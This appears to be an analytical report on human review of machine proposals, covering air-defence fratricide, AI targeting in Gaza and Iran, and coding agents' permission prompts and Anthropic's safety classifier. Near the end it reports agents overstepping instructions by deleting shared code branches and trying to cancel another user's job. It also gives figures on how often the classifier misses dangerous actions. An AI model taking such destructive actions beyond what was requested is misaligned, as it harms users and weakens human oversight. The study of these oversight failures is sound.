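The USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was also fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, as an attacker might appear. The Navy's preference for human decisions therefore did not prevent the error. Involving more people also helps less when they all expect an attack and act on the same mistaken report.

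Researchers disagree about what the crew did with the correct data. Kahn and colleagues say the crew did not seem to recognise it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the crew as rejecting it, which would make this a case of disuse. The remedy would be better grounds for trust if the crew distrusted a correct display, or a clearer display if they misread it.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents. Hawley makes a related complaint about Patriot, that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements early and tests it with users late, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign. On this view, the crew's trust matters less than the decisions that engineers and officials made years earlier.

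Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither service's approach removes the risk and that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. This is convincing, but their comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents that happened 15 years apart and involved different threats. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes accident, so it may reflect lessons learned from the accident rather than the habits that preceded it.

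### What changed after 2003

The quickest change after the F/A-18's loss was an Air Force order barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the rule largely removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units fired no more missiles during the invasion, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles, so the rule's effect on missile defence went untested. Similar restrictions remained in force in 2017.

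The Army made other changes more slowly. It accepted that the system could be wrong and added oversight to the decision to fire. It also added situations like those of 2003 to training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley says training did not become substantially longer, and that the Army still moved people on before they became proficient.

His evidence on the results is discouraging, because crews in later tests of Patriot software still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so the crews may have improved without solving the problem. Counting shootdowns would not show whether they had improved either. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is a very low rate, and a long period without an accident is weak evidence unless crews are watching equally crowded skies with permission to fire.

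The Defense Science Board wanted crews to have more control over the system's major actions. It also expected crews in future wars to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would leave them less time to exercise that control. Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with a large missile attack without a high level of automation.

One compromise would be to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. This protection would depend on the system classifying targets correctly, and in 2003 it mislabelled both targets as missiles.

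The British recommendations avoid part of this problem because they require nothing of the Patriot crew during the crucial minute. The Royal Air Force's strike commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado's cockpit to warn of every kind of IFF failure. The pilot could then have followed the existing procedure for a broken transponder. Britain was carrying out the recommendations in 2004.

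### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

Accidents can't show how often people follow bad advice, because nobody records most of the good decisions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. They then made ten more identifications, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

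After most answers, participants received a recommendation that they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told that the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and participants could then change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, chosen at random, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

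Participants switched in 23% of the cases where they could. They switched most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3 percentage points, but this increase doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and reliance then levelled off. In their equation, reliance peaks at about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, and the average participant scored 0.23. So for most of the sample, people with more background were more likely to switch their answers. A short introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to defer to it.

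Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes people who correctly changed a wrong answer. Participants also had good reason to want advice, since even in practice rounds with no time limit they averaged only 53% correct, and guessing would have given 50%.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. The cadets switched in 14% of cases, compared with 23% among 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They were more excited about AI than the public but less likely to think it was more accurate than people. The researchers see this as some evidence that military education improves calibration, though they say they cannot prove it.

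The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, so they needed advice less. By Horowitz and Kahn's equation, that would explain only about one of the nine points. The rest could come from training, the kind of person who goes to West Point, or the three years between the surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

No participant in either survey faced an incoming missile, and all of them judged the aircraft before they saw any advice. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments, judging first allowed an aid to offset some of the harm from time pressure. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw the system's missile symbol first and had about a minute to find a reason to doubt it.

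## Human approval of AI-selected targets at high tempo

Staff who plan strikes on buildings and people often have hours or days to decide, whereas air-defence crews have little time because they may be under attack. The pressure on strike planners comes mostly from commanders who want to hit many targets quickly, and from software that can propose targets faster than people can check them. Reviewers override the software when they reject a proposal, and they delay the proposals behind it when they check it slowly.

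### From data to a strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how US soldiers practise targeting. They find potential targets, identify and locate them, remove any that would be unlawful to attack, rank the rest, assign each to a unit and fire. The Army used these exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, software that supports most of those steps.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use the system. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

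People can stop the process at several points. According to the Israeli military (IDF, 2024), an analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike.

### Why approval becomes the slowest step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a target takes 5 hours and checking it takes 1, so the check is a sixth of the total time. If software cuts the finding to 5 minutes, the check takes 60 of the remaining 65 minutes, and anyone who wants to speed up the process further will look first at shortening the check.

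The number of proposals also matters. If ten reviewers each have six hours a day for checking, they have 60 hours a day in total.

| Proposals a day | Time available for each | Reviewers needed to give each an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 hours | 2 |
| 60 | 1 hour | 10 |
| 200 | 18 minutes | 34 |
| 1,000 | under 4 minutes | 167 |

If reviewers insist on spending an hour on each proposal, they will finish 60 of the 200 that arrive each day and leave 140 waiting. Their commander can find 24 more reviewers, discard proposals unread, let the queue grow, or ask for quicker checks. Quicker checks are the easiest option because they require no new staff and no one has to give up a target.

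Shorter checks let more errors through. If 10% of the 200 daily proposals are wrong, reviewers receive 20 bad targets each day. An hour-long check that caught 80% of them would let 4 through, while a one-minute check that caught 10% would let 18 through.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used two such systems in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other physical objects as targets, while Lavender connects information about people. GRIP (2025) reports that Gospel produced up to 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year from human analysts. Because this compares a maximum with an average, the usual increase may have been smaller. But even 20 targets a day would overwhelm a review process designed for one a week.

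Most public claims about how people checked AI-generated targets come from the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Their April 2024 article, republished by Progressive Hub, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. Fortune (2024) reports that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people and was right about 90% of the time, but notes that nobody had verified the sources' claims. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes the claim that the military considered this error rate tolerable.

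In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". This person spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Such a check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name. +972 Magazine later attributed the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in general, but the extract attributes the figure to only one source.

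One person working ten hours a day could review 37,000 names in three weeks at 20 seconds each, or in about five years at half an hour each. The military did not necessarily consider striking everyone on the list, but the difference shows how much time a commander short of reviewers could save with a token check.

The same article describes pressure for speed, quoting a book in which an Israeli intelligence commander complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. One of the unnamed officers described constant demands from superiors for more targets. According to The Conversation, another said the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. Haste may therefore not be the only reason people checked so little, since approving a machine's suggestion may also feel less like making one's own decision.

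The IDF says it is "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them unlawfully. It says Gospel only suggests where an analyst should look, and the analyst must then examine the suggestion independently. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack. It also says that neither system can be the sole basis for a target and that every strike needs its own assessment of the likely harm to civilians. In a statement published by the Washington Post and reprinted by NZ Herald, the military said the tools had reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate.

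These accounts conflict most directly over what the analyst does. The IDF describes a thorough examination, while the unnamed source describes a glance. The written procedure doesn't prove that analysts followed it. Ajin's car-parts plant had a written lockout rule, and supervisors watched people ignore it. The six unnamed officers' accounts aren't conclusive either, because the officers may have worked in unusually busy units or weeks. The IDF's statement omits review times and the number of rejected suggestions, which would be the most useful evidence for its side.

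More review time would not fix every error. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who spends half an hour on the same faulty data may be just as wrong as one who spends 20 seconds, and may be more confident in the decision.

### A thousand targets in a day

The best-known claim about Maven, as Probasco recounts it, is that about 20 people using it in exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If the same 20 people made all of them, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

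The comparison measures efficiency in an exercise against efficiency in a war. A general who backed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, which gave developers a strong reason to remove delays. But during the exercises, soldiers also noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

Maven has since moved from exercises to combat. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said Maven had helped find them. According to Airwars, this was the first such public admission about particular strikes. CSIS reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and estimates about 80,000 a year later.

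The largest documented use came in the war with Iran. CSIS says that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the system identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons. Defense One (2026) explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which some press reports credited with these functions, was one part of the larger Maven system.

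A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each approval could have taken longer because many people can work at once and the United States had been compiling target lists for years. Spending an hour checking each target would have taken 50 people working ten hours a day for the two days before the war. That is a small team for a military that once put 2,000 people in a single targeting cell. Rushed checks at this scale therefore result partly from staffing decisions.

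Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, defended the approach in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), saying that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. His assurance would be true even if a person spent only a second on each final decision.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and some other counts are higher. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months, so most of what follows comes from unnamed people who know its findings.

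The school stood on land once inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2016 a wall separated the school from the base, according to satellite analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the tool was not linked to the official targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

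The review before the Minab school strike was the last chance to catch the mistake. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven helped cut much of the staff's work of preparing proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected the system to notice outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

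Two human safeguards were weaker than they might have been. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to map where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Officials cited by Bloomberg said nobody from the remaining civilian-harm teams looked at the Minab site. There is also a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is optional and that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

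Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame the people who built the target lists. They say the compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that predated the war, and that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt it. On this view, more AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet for a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show AI decided on the strike by itself.

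The former officials are right about where the error began, since haste in 2026 can't explain why a wrong entry survived several earlier reviews. But a reviewer could have found the school's website in a few minutes of searching. Staff's assumptions about what Maven had already done probably mattered more than the lost review time. Relying on those assumptions was misuse of the system, and it could have happened even with a longer review. The analyst in 2019 had correctly disagreed with the official record but had no effective way to override it.

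Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some. This seems a sensible response to Minab, because software can repeat a tedious search many times without skipping steps. But it could also encourage reviewers to rely on Maven to catch errors that the new functions don't look for.

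### What the rules require

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires the weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this standard when it revised the directive in 2023. In 2024 Probasco listed the directive first among the policies that guide the military's use of AI.

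The standard doesn't specify how long a person should spend on a target or what evidence they should see. A commander who approves a strike after 20 seconds has exercised some judgment, but the standard doesn't establish whether it was enough. The directive also deals with weapons that have some autonomy of their own, while Maven presents options to a person who then orders the strike. A person aiming an ordinary missile at the wrong building is a different problem from the one the directive addresses.

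Other Pentagon documents encourage speed. The department's January 2026 AI strategy stresses moving quickly. On 9 March, nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a permanent budgeted programme in a memo that CSIS quotes. He wanted to "establish AI-enabled decisionmaking as the cornerstone" of the military's command strategy. Neither aim rules out careful review, but a commander can measure speed the same day, while investigating a mistaken strike may take months.

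A supplier's contract can also limit how its AI is used. Anthropic's terms restricted the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and CSIS reports that in 2026 the company refused to replace this restriction with permission for "any lawful use". The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company is contesting in court. The restriction would not have prevented hurried approvals, because a weapon that waits for a person's order is not fully autonomous.

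Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. They have mostly focused on weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. A rule against those weapons would have little effect on Gospel, Lavender and Maven as long as someone approves each target. To cover these systems, a treaty would have to define what counts as a real review.

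### Does faster software leave more time to think?

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Its best evidence is a remark by Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven. He said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a program gathers the data, analysts have far more time for judgment.

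But the time for each target also depends on how many targets there are. Even if software did all the gathering, the time spent on analysis could grow only about 33-fold, from 3% of the working day to 100%. With ten times as many targets, analysts could then spend about three times as long on each one as before, but with fifty times as many, they would have only two-thirds as long. CSIS cites an unnamed official who credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with another fivefold gain, for a combined fiftyfold gain.

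Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, and faster targeting need not mean that a military hits proportionately more targets. An army that uses Maven to replace 2,000 people with 20 has used the gain to cut staff. It could instead have kept 200 people and moved most of them to checking. Careful review takes less labor with the software, but commanders decide whether to use the gain for review, more targets or a smaller staff.

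### What rejection rates could show

The share of proposals that reviewers reject would help show whether they are really checking. With hour-long checks, reviewers in the invented example would reject 16 of the 20 bad targets, or 8% of all 200 proposals. With one-minute checks, they would reject 2, or 1%.

A low rejection rate can mean that reviewers are approving targets without enough scrutiny or that the software is usually right. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, careful reviewers would also reject about 1% of its targets. To distinguish the two, a military would need a separate team to re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected targets without knowing the first reviewers' decisions. It could also compare busy days with quiet ones. If rejections fell from 8% to 1% when proposals multiplied, and the separate team found more errors among the targets approved on busy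 days, tempo would be the likely cause.

Another method would be to insert false proposals, such as a school with an outdated military label, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, with images of fake weapons. A military would have to prevent anyone from ordering a strike on these false targets.

Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published rejection rates or review times for these systems. Maven carries approval requests through the chain of command, so the Pentagon may already hold much of the data. Secrecy about individual targets is a reasonable objection to releasing the records, but monthly counts of proposals and rejections, with median review times, would reveal much less. Congress is considering requiring the Pentagon to hand over its Minab report, which could at least show how long the last reviewer spent on the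 school.

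## Software developers who stop approving each step

Software developers also have to check a machine's proposals faster than they comfortably can, though lives rarely depend on the result. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a task, such as fixing a bug. Many agents ask for approval before doing anything risky, but developers who tire of answering can turn these requests off.

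### What a permission prompt costs

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result before choosing the next. It can read a file without approval because reading changes nothing. Under its original default settings, it paused before editing a file or running a command and showed the proposed action to the developer, who approved or refused it.

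An approval prompt is a protective stop, and a prompt for a harmless command is a false stop. Answering takes one keypress, but judging the command takes longer because the developer has to remember what the agent is working on and figure out what the command would change. A developer who has turned to other work may not see the prompt for several minutes, and the agent waits until they answer.

A hypothetical agent needs 30 minutes for a task and asks permission 40 times. A developer who watches for the prompts and spends 15 seconds reading each one adds 10 minutes. A developer who works on something else and takes 2 minutes to notice each prompt adds 80 minutes, so the task takes nearly two hours.

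Prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show the command but not its effect on the developer's files. A short, routine-looking command may run a script whose contents the developer hasn't seen. The paper examined 290 reports of mishandled files, and in 105 of them the user's review contributed to the mishandling. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both.

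### From approving everything to approving nothing

With automatic approval, the agent acts without asking the developer. Full automatic approval disables the approval check, and several designs fall between that and requiring approval for every step.

| Design | What happens to a risky action | When the developer sees a prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | It waits | Every time | The developer stops reading |
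| Always-allow rules | It runs if it matches a rule | When no rule matches | A rule may allow more than the developer meant |
| Isolated environment (sandbox) | It runs but can't affect anything outside | When the agent needs something outside | Somebody has to set it up correctly |
| Classifier | Another AI model allows or blocks it | After repeated blocks | The model misses some dangerous actions |
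| Full automatic approval | It runs | Never | Nothing stops a mistake |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. But a sandbox hinders tasks that need the network or other systems, and each new exception takes work to configure.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that can't change anything and edits inside the project's folder go ahead without the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier reads the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter checks each of these actions first, and a slower check re-examines any that the filter flags.

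In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions in employees' real sessions. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Relaxing the threshold in the earlier factory example involved the same trade-off. The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted.

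The classifier has one clear advantage over a factory interlock. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The developer hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most false stops therefore don't interrupt the developer, who then has much less reason to switch the protection off.

Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, adopted the classifier because prompts were pushing its engineers towards full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could account for the figure.

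### How approval changes with experience

Most of the usage data come from Anthropic, which is reporting on its own product and stands to gain if people trust it to run unattended. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. In the study, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

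Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and take over when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let the agent work uninterrupted in more than 90% of turns.

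The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The experienced group therefore consists of very heavy users, who may have been more inclined to use automatic approval from the start. Some of the change may also come from beginners keeping the default settings until they learn that others exist.

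By the summer, Anthropic had reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account of the classifier. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

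As with military targets, a high approval rate may just mean that most of the proposals were sound. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they spot a harmful command.

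### A dangerous command among the prompts

To measure whether people check what they approve, Anthropic had a research vendor run the kind of test airports use on luggage screeners. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

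Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 the tester refused one that the classifier allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake could not destroy their own work, so they may have clicked faster than they would have at their jobs. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if developers on real projects caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve more than half of them.

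The same post compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions manually and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. People chose their own settings, though, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic concludes that the classifier is at least as safe as the average person clicking through prompts, and in August 2026 it began making the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. Its engineers had earlier conceded that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Later usage data will be weaker evidence of what people prefer, because a beginner who doesn't approve individual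 actions may never have changed the default settings.

### Careless or watching

The planted-command test supports the view that people stop reading prompts, but it doesn't show whether experienced users are careless. A developer who no longer reads prompts might still follow the agent's work and stop it when it goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits that account, but it could also have other causes. Someone who has turned off the prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action, so they can only stop one by interrupting. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

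The reasons for interrupting only partly support the watching account. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The other reasons listed were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. These interruptions keep the work on course and save time, but few seem to have been meant to prevent damage. Claude assigned the reasons itself, so the percentages are approximate.

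Developers' accounts suggest that pressure to deliver matters too. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. The study warns that repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company that treats every approval in its records as a sign of trust could overestimate how much its developers trust the agent.

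Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none. This may be because people who give agents more freedom also come across more incidents, but the finding still gives reason to doubt that warnings alone will make developers check.

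It makes sense to concentrate on reading the finished code, because a developer can test it and reject it before anyone uses it. But an agent can delete a database or send a password somewhere without leaving any trace in the code. A developer who watches the agent work can interrupt it after it has spent five minutes rewriting the wrong file, but a delete command may finish before anyone can react.

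Data from outside Anthropic are also inconclusive. *AI Agent Autonomy*, published in jellyfishresearch, a newsletter from the software-analytics vendor Jellyfish, found low human involvement in 9% of short turns and 83% of the longest. It defines a turn as a stretch of work between human inputs, so long turns were almost bound to show little involvement. Its records also don't show whether a person was interrupting the agent or giving it more information.

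Researchers could get better evidence by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in the sessions of experienced developers who use automatic approval on their own projects. Many developers should interrupt the action before it finishes, or at least notice it soon afterwards, if they are watching, whereas most would find out late or never if they are careless. Researchers would also need to follow the same people as they gain experience, and count interruptions per hour of the agent's work instead of per turn. A person who interrupts once every 20 minutes will interrupt a larger share of turns if the turns get longer, even without watching more closely.

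### Agents that did more than people asked

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and they can exist both on the engineer's computer and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and deleted those that matched a pattern.

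The engineer had approved a cleanup but had not said which branches were old or whether to include the shared copies. Anthropic says the engineer may have meant only the local copies. It attributes such cases to overeagerness, in which the agent tries to help but does more than the user intended. Anthropic does not say whether the engineer saw a prompt for the deletion or had switched prompts off.

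In another case from the log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. Again, the user had approved a goal in a few words, and the agent filled in the detail that determined whether the action was harmful.

Anthropic chose and adapted these examples to show what its classifier should block, so they can't show how often agents do such things. But they match what participants described in *Let the Agent Do It?*, where agents did more than people had asked while staying inside the folders they were allowed to use. They could do this because permission to change a folder covers everything in it, however small the task.

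The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. In the first case, a prompt showing that the command would permanently delete 30 branches from the shared server would have been much more informative to the engineer than the command itself. Such prompts would work best if they were rare, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 95% of the dangerous commands after 50 routine prompts.

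The classifier is also less reliable when requests are vague. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A specific request, such as "delete the branches on my laptop that I have already merged", takes a developer a few more seconds to type but makes the judgement easier for both the agent and the classifier.

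### A company that set out to double its output

Companies usually have another check after the agent finishes. The developer submits the change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and the company merges it into the main code if the reviewer is satisfied. Faster agents put pressure on that check as well.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, and named merged pull requests per engineer as the measure of progress. The company set no spending limit on the AI tools.

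| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

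Together, the volume and the review rates imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review as before (32% of 3.1 times the earlier volume, compared with 11% of the earlier volume). The number of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer also rose, by about two-thirds, but the supply of new code grew much faster. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

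Late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The target counted merged pull requests and did not reward careful review, but He and colleagues did not estimate the target's effect on review. Output rose mainly as each developer adopted AI and gained experience with it, and barely changed when the target was announced.

The shift did not cause an obvious fall in quality. Reverts, which undo merged changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The automated reviewers may have caught many errors that people would have caught. But these measures don't count faults that nobody has noticed, and they don't show whether working code will be hard to maintain later.

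He and his colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out problems that develop more slowly. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5 and that company-wide trends account for the rest of the doubling. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it had generous budgets and many new projects, so gains at other firms are likely to be smaller.

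They recommend that firms pair any output target with targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. At this company, a reviewer with twice the workload could keep up by approving changes without comment, and each of those approvals helped a colleague meet the output target.
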